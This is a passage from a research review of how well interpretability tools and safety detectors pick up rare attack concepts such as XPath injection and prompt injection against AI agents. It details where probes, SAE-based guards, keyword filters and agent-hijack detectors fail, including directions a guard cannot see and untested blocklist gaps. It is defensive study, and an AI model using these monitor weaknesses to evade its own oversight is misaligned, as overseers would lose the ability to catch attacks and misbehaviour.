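The measurements have some weaknesses. The method counts a feature as missing even if it ranks sixth at the last token, and it covers only concepts with one-word names. The definition of "dead" can also include working features for rare concepts. A working feature for something that occurs once per billion tokens has about a 99% chance of staying inactive through a sample of 10 million tokens.

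The biggest uncertainty is whether features were missing because the concepts were rare in the SAEs' training data or because they were rare in the model's pretraining data. Templeton and colleagues could not tell, because the two datasets were very similar and concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other.

### Larger dictionaries

Many entries in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, and later training methods reduced this problem. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) replaced the activity penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* strongest entries for each activation. They also started the encoder and decoder with matching directions, and added a second loss that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Up to 90% of entries died in their tests without these measures, compared with only 7% in a dictionary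 of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

That leaves about 15 million live entries, more than in the Claude dictionary twice its size. The 2024 rule would put the threshold at about once per 15 million tokens, though the rule may not apply to a different model and training method.

Size alone still looks like an expensive way to reach rare concepts. The reconstruction error of these SAEs followed a power law in training compute, plus a constant:

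error = 0.09 + 0.056*C*^−0.084

*C* is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. Because the exponent is so small, halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Including the constant improved the fit considerably. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain some structure, or noise, that an SAE can't capture. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

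The amount of training text also affects which concepts an SAE can learn. The GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept with a frequency of once per billion would appear about 40 times. Even with a billion unused entries, an SAE could not learn a concept if its training text contained too few examples to fit an entry to it.

Some extra entries also go to concepts that the smaller dictionary already covered. The smallest Claude dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each more specific. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of features for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. Both kinds of growth reduce the loss, but only features for new concepts extend coverage.

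### Combining SAEs of different sizes

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tried to separate the two kinds of growth. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries on GPT-2, a small older model, and compared the directions of their entries by cosine similarity. They called an entry in a larger SAE novel if its similarity to every entry in the smaller one was 0.7 or less. They called the other entries reconstruction features, meaning copies or finer versions of something the smaller SAE already had.

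The larger SAE, with 1,536 entries instead of 768, had 657 novel features and 879 reconstruction features. Adding features to the smaller SAE one at a time reduced the reconstruction error for 628 of the novel features. It increased the error for 598 of the reconstruction features, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar feature.

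They collected novel features from SAEs of increasing size into a combined dictionary of 40,214 entries, which reconstructed activations better than their 98,304-entry SAE. This was partly because it used more entries at once. A smaller combined dictionary, with 10,485 entries, had about 110 active on each token, compared with 44 for a slightly larger ordinary SAE. An ordinary SAE with a weaker penalty on active entries would also reconstruct better, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining features across SAEs.

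Stitching makes more room for rare concepts by leaving out finer versions of common features. It doesn't find anything that all the original SAEs missed, and the 40,214-entry dictionary required training nearly as many entries in total as the largest SAE has. Bussmann and Leask also sorted features by novelty rather than frequency, so a novel feature can represent a common phrase such as "make sure".

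### Specialised SAEs

Another way to get a feature for a rare concept is to make the concept common in the SAE's training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this for physics in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with a general SAE of 16,384 entries for Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, and a seed sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used the seed to search a general web collection for related text, then trained the SAE further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. To test the result, they listed the ten vocabulary tokens that each entry promotes most strongly and checked how many of the tokens in physics papers were among the top ten for at least one entry.

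The specialised SAE covered a much higher share of the rare tokens than one trained further on the whole web collection. Both started from the same SAE and used activations from the same model, Gemma-2b, so the model's pretraining data can't explain the difference. The result shows that an SAE's own training data affects which rare features it finds, which answers part of the question the Claude measurements left open. The model's training data could still matter too. The test counted tokens, which are only a stand-in for concepts.

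Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss treats rare material. Instead of averaging the loss over the *n* examples in a batch, they used a tilted loss:

(1/*t*) log[(e^(*tL*₁) + … + e^(*tL*ₙ))/*n*]

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, their average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 with *t* = 1 and 4.9 with *t* = 10, so at high *t* training concentrates on the worst case, which is often rare. In tests on a tiny model trained on children's stories, using the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. It also made entries broader, which helps detect rare concepts but makes it harder to adjust one concept alone.

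A practical test used short professional biographies. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. They then used SAE features to find and remove what the classifier had learned about gender, and measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of job and gender:

| Features used | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
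|---|---|---|
| None removed | 24.4% | – |
| General SAE | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAE | 88.5% | 89.5% |

The specialised SAEs, which needed only five example biographies as a seed, did much better at first, but retraining the classifier after removing the features nearly closed the gap. Gender is also not a rare concept, so this result is better evidence that specialised features fit their subject closely than that they reveal rare concepts.

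For XPath injection, a handful of tutorials could serve as the seed. But a poor seed would produce a poor SAE, and having to choose the subject first gives up much of the advantage of an unsupervised method. This approach would suit a security team that is already worried about specific lesser-known attacks, but not one looking for attacks it hasn't thought of.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens doesn't learn a dictionary at all. It uses the model's own vocabulary, with one direction for each token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the method, mainly with tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like an LRE, it rests on averaged Jacobians, but it averages them over 1,000 ordinary passages instead of a few subjects of one relation:

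*J* = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_*t*, for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*_*t* is the activation at position *t* in the layer under study, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by *J* and passes the result to the model's decoder. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. In one example, the lens showed Sonnet 4.5 identifying suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads.

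The lens takes little compute and needs no labels, but it can only represent concepts as single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers tested 126 questions that require the model to use an intermediate concept without stating it. The lens usually found the concept when its name was a single token, but its success rate fell sharply as names got longer. Averaging the scores of all the tokens in a name didn't help.

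This limitation mostly affects rare concepts because developers usually build vocabularies by frequency. A common procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full, so rare words stay split into several tokens.

Suppose a model encodes two concepts equally strongly, as directions of length one. The first has its own token, whose lens direction matches the concept exactly, so it scores 1. The second has a name that begins with a fragment shared by the names of three other concepts. If these four concepts are perpendicular and the fragment's lens direction lies midway between them, the second concept scores only 1/√4 = 0.5. The shared fragment alone could therefore push it out of the top ten.

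Neither "SQL injection" nor "XPath injection" is likely to be a single token, but "SQL" probably is one, while "XPath" may split into "X" and "Path". A monitor that looks for the full name could miss XPath injection, but one that looks for "injection" near words such as "query" or "attack" might catch both.

The paper offers two extensions for longer names. For the template lens, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to a chosen word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, μ_*w*, and computed a direction for the word:

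*t*_*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ_*w* − μ)

μ is the average over all words, and Σ describes how activations normally vary, so the formula plays down directions in which they vary a great deal anyway. λ*I* is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. The template lens worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens. Since it read the same model, the original lens must have been missing concepts that were there.

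The researchers built templates for about 12,700 common words, which again favours frequent concepts. Someone could add a template for "XPath injection" using a few hundred passages, but this would work only if the passages lead the model to expect that term. If the model expects "SQL injection" instead, the template will represent the wrong attack.

The oracle lens replaces the fixed list with another model trained to propose whole phrases. For faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which names the actual bug. It requires training two extra models, and its phrases explained only 31% of the variation in the activations on average (after adjusting for how much they normally vary). Its training phrases came from a chat model's replies, where obscure terms are presumably rare.

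The lens can also miss a concept whose name is one ordinary word. A passage in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The word appeared when the model was asked about the time of the events. The model had used the tense correctly in both cases. The paper therefore recommends using the lens to flag transcripts for review, not as a complete monitor, and warns that a plan may not show up clearly if its key concept has no single-token name.

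### Why a feature might be missing

If neither tool finds XPath injection, the model may lack the concept, the tools' training data may have contained too little of it, or the tools' formats may be unable to express it. Only the first explanation supports the claim that rare concepts are badly represented.

The simplest way to check whether the model has the concept is to ask it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them, so gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain the missing features. For XPath injection, a researcher could describe the attack without naming it and ask the model what it is and how to prevent it. A probe on the raw activations provides a second test, as long as it also rejects harmless passages about XPath. If the model can't answer and probes fail at every layer, the concept is probably absent,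 or its signal is too weak to stand out from the interference that Smith and colleagues describe.

A shortage of training data is mainly a problem for SAEs. The researcher can test for it by training one copy of the SAE further on text rich in XPath injection and another on the same amount of unrelated text. If only the first copy gains a feature that works on new passages, the original SAE was trained on too little text about XPath injection. The Jacobian lens depends much less on the passages used to build it. It beat two older lenses with only ten passages, so if it misses a concept, its vocabulary is the more likely cause.

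For the lens, the check on format is to build a template for the full name and try it on new passages. For an SAE, the problem may be that several entries share the concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could express with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. A probe that uses all the entries together can pick up such a combination:

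| Probe on raw activations | Probe on all SAE entries | Best single entry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model lacks the concept at this layer |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The SAE lost the concept |
| Works | Works | Fails | Several entries share the concept |

A probe can easily fit its training examples by chance when it has millions of entries to choose from, so all these comparisons need passages that weren't used in training. The last row would support building detectors from SAE features, as long as they combine entries instead of relying on a single one.

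Finding a feature after extra training doesn't prove that the model has the concept, because an SAE may reflect its dataset more than the model. Activations depend on the text as well as on what the model learned in pretraining. An SAE trained on thousands of passages about XPath injection might learn a feature for the word "XPath" and its usual neighbours, even if the model doesn't represent them as part of an attack. Muhamed and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained repeatedly on the seed data. Their SAEs improved on similar physics papers but got worse on physics text in a question-and-answer format.

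One control is to train the same SAE on activations from an untrained copy of the model, using the same passages. If an entry in this second SAE detects XPath injection just as well, it must be responding to the text itself.

A stronger test is to change a feature's activation and see how the model's output changes. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on functions that add numbers. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its normal maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Similarly, if a feature represents XPath injection, turning it up while the model reviews a harmless XML query should make the model warn about an attack.

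## Building a detector when examples of a threat are scarce

Even if a model represents XPath injection well, a detector still has to make use of that representation, and its builders may have only a handful of real attacks to learn from. That is a matter for the second link, from representation to detector. Pretraining frequency can affect different parts of a detector:

| Part of the detector | How a low pretraining frequency could weaken it |
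|---|---|
| Features that a probe reads | The monitored model represents the attack weakly, so the probe gets a weak signal |
| Synthetic training examples | The model that writes them knows little about the attack and gets it wrong |
| Terms on a blocklist | The text or model that supplies the terms leaves out the attack's names |
| Background knowledge of a prompted monitor | The model can't fill in what the written description leaves out |

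The model that writes the training examples may differ from the model being probed, and the attack could be much rarer in one model's pretraining text than in the other's. For example, a team might train a probe on Gemma's activations using conversations that DeepSeek wrote.

Bad synthetic examples are probably the easiest of these problems to overlook. Suppose a team asks a generator model for 300 XPath injection attempts, and it mostly writes SQL injections with a few XML words added. The probe then learns to detect SQL injection, but the team sees no sign of the problem because the probe scores well on test examples from the same generator.

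### How many examples a probe needs

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to study what information activations contain and later turned them into safety monitors. Developers usually train these monitors on synthetic data because real examples are scarce. Checkervarty measured how quickly probes improve as developers add more synthetic data.

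Checkervarty trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The fourteen evaluation sets each contained a different kind of conversation. Those for high-stakes situations covered chatbot conversations, medical transcripts, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of a model using software tools. Four language models wrote the training conversations, half of which were positive examples. Each probe was trained on 10 to 590 conversations, usually with eight random draws at each size.

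With conversations by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose prompt described the kinds in the evaluation, the average AUROC on Gemma-3-27B rose as follows:

| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The first two concepts gained almost nothing after 170 conversations, while the instruction probe was still improving at 590. To compare such curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

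AUROC(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*)/(1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k*)

Here *n* is the number of training conversations, *L* is the starting score, *U* is the level the curve approaches, and *k* is its steepness. When *n* equals *m*, the fraction is half of *U* − *L*, so *m* is the number of conversations that gives half the possible gain. A probe trained on *m* conversations is still far from a finished detector. If its AUROC starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.96, it has reached only 0.73.

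The instruction evaluation has six kinds of conversation and the others have four each, so one might expect instruction to need more data for that reason alone. Checkervarty tested this by training on one kind alone, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. The medians for synthetic conversations were:

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations for half the gain, own kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
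| Conversations for half the gain, whole mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain left without the own kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A single kind was about equally easy to learn under all three concepts, but the concepts differed in how much a probe learned from the other kinds. A model can fail to follow instructions in unrelated ways, for instance by refusing a harmless request or embellishing a text it should only summarise. A probe that learns to spot refusals learns little about embellishment. With real conversations, the transfer figure for harmful replies was 0.75, again between those for the other two concepts.

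How a model represents the different kinds may not predict how well a probe transfers between them. Checkervarty found that the directions separating positive from negative examples were about equally spread out for all three concepts, even though transfer differed a lot. So a probe trained on other injections might still detect XPath injection, even if XPath injection has its own direction in the model's activations.

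The source of the training conversations also affected performance. Own-kind probes trained on synthetic conversations levelled off at median AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96, while those trained on real ones reached 0.99 or more. Adding more synthetic conversations of the same kind did not close the gap, but generating them from prompts based on real samples raised the level by up to 0.23.

Across all the concepts, the choice of model that wrote the training conversations explained at most 5% of the variation in how many conversations a probe needed. Within instruction following, it explained 22% to 25%, about as much as the kind of conversation did. An instruction probe trained on 590 conversations written by DeepSeek had an AUROC of 0.93, while one trained on the same number written by Nemotron-3-Ultra had an AUROC of 0.71.

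The individual estimates of *m* are rough. For about a third of the curves that showed a gain, the plausible range spans more than a factor of ten. The study also covers only three concepts and reports AUROC, not recall at a strict threshold.

### Applying this to a lesser-known attack

Checkervarty did not vary pretraining frequency or test attack techniques, so applying the study's results to XPath injection is an inference. If each injection technique behaves like a kind of conversation, a dozen good examples, including harmless ones, could provide half the gain. A security engineer can write that many by hand, and whether the examples are correct would then matter more than how many there are.

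How many examples a mixed training set needs depends on how well techniques transfer to one another. Checkervarty estimates the multiplier as

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

where *K* is the number of kinds and *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. Suppose a monitor has to cover six injection techniques, and each would need 10 examples on its own for half the gain. If *T* is 0.95, *R* is 1.5 and the mixture needs about 15 examples in total. If *T* is 0.6, *R* is 5 and it needs about 50. This rule came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 evaluation sets with real conversations, and on 8 of 13 with synthetic ones.

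Frequency could still matter in two ways that the study leaves open. If XPath injection is rare in the generator's training data, the generator may write poor examples, and the probe trained on them would perform worse. If it is rare in the monitored model's training data, that model may represent it too weakly for a probe to detect, even with perfect training examples. Comparing a probe trained on hand-checked examples with one trained on generated examples would help to distinguish these problems. If only the probe trained on generated examples performs badly, the problem is the quality of those examples.

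### Whether a general sign of harm is enough

The main argument against a frequency effect is that a detector may not need to recognise the specific attack. Attacks might share a feature such as harmful intent, and models are trained on a lot of text about people trying to cause harm. A probe for this feature could catch XPath injection even if the model represents the term poorly.

Some probes do very well at detecting harmful prompts. In a study for the USENIX Security conference, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, report accuracy of up to 99% before the model starts to answer. They trained probes on 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home, written to match the explicit ones in structure. They then combined several layers into one detector and tested it on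 other collections:

| Test collection | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| I2P | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MMA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Labelled | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

SneakyPrompt and MMA contain more explicit material, and I2P adds violence, hate and self-harm. The Labelled collection is the furthest from the training data because it mixes tweets, requests for harmful behaviour and synthetic examples, and the AUROC on it fell to about 0.75 or below. So the 99% shows that a probe can separate one familiar type of harmful prompt from harmless text, but not that it would recognise an unfamiliar attack. Sexual and violent content is also presumably common in pretraining text, so even good results on new collections of it would be weak evidence that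 a probe can detect lesser-known attacks.

The probes may also have relied on individual words. In Qwen3-4B, probes on the first layer's output could already separate the two groups well, even though the model has done very little processing by that point. Liu and colleagues interpret this as safety-related signals emerging early, but a few distinctive words could produce the same result.

Scores also vary a lot between benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that its probes on Llama-3.1-8B had F1 scores of 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) The paper concludes that safety information is linearly separable. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of the model's activation vectors needs only about 4,000, so the result doesn't show that a single direction would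 be enough.

#### What the probes learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect harm or something simpler. Their probes exceeded 98% accuracy on new prompts from the collections used in training, but did far worse on other collections. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the collections used in training, so high accuracy there doesn't require understanding harm.

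They then had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the altered prompts from the AdvBench collection. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the share fell to 4%. The probe was therefore reacting largely to how the prompts were phrased. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

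A probe that learns phrasing might catch a request about a lesser-known attack, such as XPath injection, because the request is phrased like other harmful ones. If the probe relies on alarming words instead, it might miss the same request because "XPath" isn't one of the words it learned.

These results don't show that the models lack a general harm feature. Wang and colleagues took harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, which differ in style as well as content, so a probe could separate them by style without learning anything about harm. Two of Checkervarty's evaluation sets avoid this problem by pairing a harmful and a harmless reply to the same dilemma. Probes couldn't use the topic of the question to tell the replies apart, yet they reached average AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.97. A probe can evidently learn something closer to harm when its training data describes the right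 contrast.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that different attacks share a direction. David and Fomin trained probes on several collections of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections, and tested the probes on a collection left out of training. They scored the attacks in each collection against the same pool of harmless prompts, so differences between harmless sets couldn't distort the comparison.

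In some tests, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it. This raised the average AUROC by almost 4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 3 on Gemma-4-12B. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain in AUROC came mostly from asking for a classification, not from telling the model what to look for. Naming the real classes helped only at strict thresholds.

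On Gemma, the instruction also seemed to align directions that had differed between attack sources, and the AUROC for transfer to a new source rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. David and Fomin claim only that the signal transfers better, not that their probes detect harmfulness itself. The attacks were unseen but not necessarily rare, since nobody counted how often the techniques appear in the models' pretraining text.

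For XPath injection, the argument from shared features is much stronger for some inputs than for others. If a user asks a chatbot to write an injection that gets past a login page, the purpose is clear from the request, and a general representation of harmful intent could be enough to flag it. But a monitor of web traffic receives only the text that the attacker typed into the form, perhaps a few quotation marks and a condition. That text doesn't express harmful intent, so the model has to represent what the text would do to the query.

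A detector could look for anomalies instead. XPath syntax in a name field is unusual regardless of what the model knows about attacks, and its low frequency might make it stand out more. But the detector would also flag harmless XPath from a developer testing a form, as would a probe that responds to rarity.

### Guards that use SAE features

A guard can also apply written rules to the features of a sparse autoencoder. This lets a person see why it blocked a prompt, but the rules can only use features that are in the autoencoder's dictionary.

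Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, built a guard like this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained an SAE with 8,192 entries on activations for 1,500 harmful prompts, then removed most of the entries:

| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Train the SAE | 8,192 |
| Remove entries with an average activation of 0.005 or less | 473 |
| Remove entries that respond to stock phrases, punctuation and similar text | 134 |

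Blocking a prompt if any of the 134 remaining features was highly active caught 93% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91% of harmless ones. Requiring all 134 to be active caught no harmful prompts. The best rule tested blocked a prompt when at least eight features were highly active on the same token. On 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, it caught 79% of the harmful ones and blocked 22% of the harmless ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 100 attacks, that would mean about 79 true alerts and 2,138 false ones.

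A lesser-known attack can be left out at several stages. The 1,500 prompts may contain no example of it, in which case the SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for it. If the SAE does learn one, the cutoff on average activation may remove it. Suppose two features both have a strength of 1 whenever they are active. One is active on 1 token in 100, so its average is 0.01 and the guard keeps it. The other is active on 1 token in 1,000, so its average is 0.001 and the cutoff removes it, even though it may be a perfect sign of one attack.

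Even SQL injection could disappear this way if the 1,500 prompts rarely mentioned it.

The activations in this guard have 2,048 numbers, and the strength of each SAE entry depends on one weighted sum of them. With only the 134 entries left after the removal, there are at least 2,048 − 134 = 1,914 perpendicular directions in which an activation can change without affecting the guard. If an XPath attack differs from a harmless XPath query only along those directions, no rule on the 134 features can distinguish them, though a probe on the raw activations still could.

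The attack would probably activate some of the remaining features. Aswal and Hudelot found that all 134 were active for several categories of harm, so a broad feature may catch an attack that has no feature of its own. But broad features are also more likely to respond to harmless text.

A feature can also look useful only because of one dataset. For example, a feature for email formatting may do little more than identify messages from one collection of emails. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) proposes checking classifiers that use SAE features by comparing a feature's weight before and after removing one collection from the training data. If the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the feature depended heavily on that collection. But removing such features may not fix the detector. David and Fomin cite an earlier study by Fomin in which these features did not explain why classifiers did worse on new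 collections.

Passing this check means only that a feature doesn't depend on one collection. If XPath injection is missing from all of them, the check can't test whether the feature detects it. Using a raw-activation probe alongside the rules would cover some of this gap, but its alerts would be harder to explain.

### A term list followed by a classifier

Some detectors start with a list of words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to find biology documents that could be relevant to biological threats and remove them from a model's pretraining data. Like many security monitors, it uses a low-compute first stage to select what a more careful second stage checks.

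The first stage of the filter counts how many blocklist terms each document contains. The filter keeps documents with fewer than two, which made up about 92% of the pretraining documents, without further review. The rest go to a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold.

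The classifier can reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a document that the blocklist has let through, so the recall of the whole filter can't exceed the blocklist's. If the blocklist catches 80% of the relevant documents and the classifier flags 90% of those, the filter catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the relevant documents.

#### Choosing the terms

O'Brien and colleagues started with 15,231 papers that experts had marked as relevant. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to occur in general text. It then classified each term on its own as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. Finally, the researchers counted each term's occurrences in the relevant papers and in a larger set of general biology papers, and kept the term only if at least 40% of them were in the relevant papers. This left 6,178 terms.

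A rare term can still make this list. A name that occurs in a single relevant paper and nowhere else passes the 40% test. A name is missing if it occurs in none of the papers or if Llama rejects it. Llama judges each term without the surrounding paper, so it may reject a name because it was rare in the pretraining data, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test for this.

A document that used only terms missing from the list would go straight into the training data without reaching the classifier. It is less clear how often this happens, because the list contains broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells" as well as names of viruses. A full scientific paper on an obscure subject would probably contain two of these broad terms, so the filter may catch it even if the subject's name is not on the list. A short document with little technical vocabulary is more likely to contain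 too few listed terms to be flagged.

#### What 98% recall measures

The blocklist's reported recall of about 98% may not mean such misses are rare, because the test documents shared much of their vocabulary with the papers that supplied the terms. The test documents were different papers from the same expert collection, along with versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams.

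O'Brien and colleagues also tested on a second set that added ordinary web documents. These would be a better test of unfamiliar vocabulary, but they were taken from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist was bound to catch all of them.

The published figures fit this exactly. Without the web documents, the test split contains 9,782 relevant documents, and a recall of 98.02% means that the blocklist caught about 9,588. If it also caught all 1,027 relevant web documents, the total would be 10,615 out of 10,809, or 98.21%, which is the recall reported for the larger set. The drop in precision from 58% to 44% also fits a blocklist that flags every added document, relevant or not.

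So neither test measures how many relevant web documents the blocklist misses. To find out, the researchers would have to draw a random sample from the 92% it let through and label them by hand or with a strong model. The same goes for a security team that uses keywords to decide which requests its main monitor reads. If the monitor is tested only on requests that contain the keywords, the team will never see the attacks the keywords missed.

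#### From missing knowledge to a written description

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. They filtered the main pretraining data with the blocklist alone, removing every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. For one version, they also used the classifier during the final phase of training to keep more harmless documents.

On biology questions that other models couldn't answer from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43% without filtering to about 34% with it. Guessing would give 25%. The remaining accuracy above guessing may come partly from documents the filter missed and partly from general knowledge of biology. The result also gives limited support to the first link, because removing text about a subject reduced what the models knew about it. It doesn't show how the models represented what they still knew.

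The filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt. This is a weakness of filtering for open models, since someone can look up the information and paste it in. But it is encouraging for prompted monitors, because it suggests a written description can partly make up for what a model did not learn in pretraining. However, answering a question from a passage is easier than spotting an attack in a long stream of requests, and a description only helps with what it covers. A description of XPath injection that also explains what ordinary XPath queries look like would give the monitor more useful information than a definition of the attack alone.

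## What published detector tests show about unfamiliar attacks

The third step in the argument is that a weaker signal in a detector leads to missed attacks. A direct test would compare how often a detector catches a famous attack and a lesser-known one matched on description. A narrow search of recent papers found no such study, though one may exist. For now, the evidence comes from tests with other aims.

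The closest published tests concern flaws in code rather than live attacks. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* reports worse results on flaw types that seldom occur in real software, but it doesn't let us compare our two examples. SQL injection and XPath injection both belong to CWE-707, a broad category in MITRE's catalogue that the study counts as "Common", although models did relatively badly on it. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models are less likely to identify less common flaw types. The example given is path traversal, where an attacker edits a file path to reach files outside the intended folder. Path traversal is a standard topic in web security, so "less common" can hardly mean little known.

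### Infrequent attacks and false alerts

An AI agent with access to email, payments or a web browser may read a page that contains an attacker's instructions and start following them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that check an agent's tool calls for signs of such hijacking. They first audited eleven published evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation. No evaluation tested more than one share, and six did not test on a second benchmark or data source.

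Hijacks are probably much less frequent in practice than in test data. To see what difference that makes, the researchers trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five domains, such as banking and coding. It contains 5,536 hijacked sessions, 4,000 ordinary harmless ones, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless but resemble attacks. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. Choosing the threshold on test data would have made the results look better than a company could expect.

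One detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Its features were the number of calls to each tool and ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' output. It had an AUROC of 0.879. At the chosen threshold, its recall was 0.771 and its false-positive rate 0.192. Its precision then depends on π, the share of sessions with a hijack:

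precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

With hijacks in 2% of sessions, this gives

0.02 × 0.771 / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 / (0.0154 + 0.1882) = 0.076

Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 involve a hijack. The detector catches about 15 of them and also flags about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In a test with equal numbers of hijacked and harmless sessions, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 0.80, so a balanced test would not reveal how often its alerts are false when hijacks are rare.

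The mix of harmless sessions matters about as much. The detector flags 12% of the ordinary ones and 39% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A GRU, a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order, ranked sessions better, with an AUROC of 0.936. Its precision was still only 0.238, and it caught 68% of the hijacks.

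These figures concern infrequent attacks, but low attack rates could also indirectly make lesser-known attacks harder to detect. At a 2% attack rate, the first detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.192 to about 0.016 for half its alerts to be real, even if its recall stayed at 0.771. A team would have to raise the alert threshold considerably to achieve that, and the detector would first miss attacks with weaker signals, which could include lesser-known ones.

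### Unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues next looked at tools that were missing from the training data. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool the detector saw in training. To vary it, they hid some of the tool names at test time and left the sessions otherwise unchanged:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
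|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The GRU was best and the behaviour-only detector worst when all tools were known, and this order reversed when none were. The order changed when about half the tool calls involved known tools. At 48%, the detector with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.825, no better than the one that used behaviour alone.

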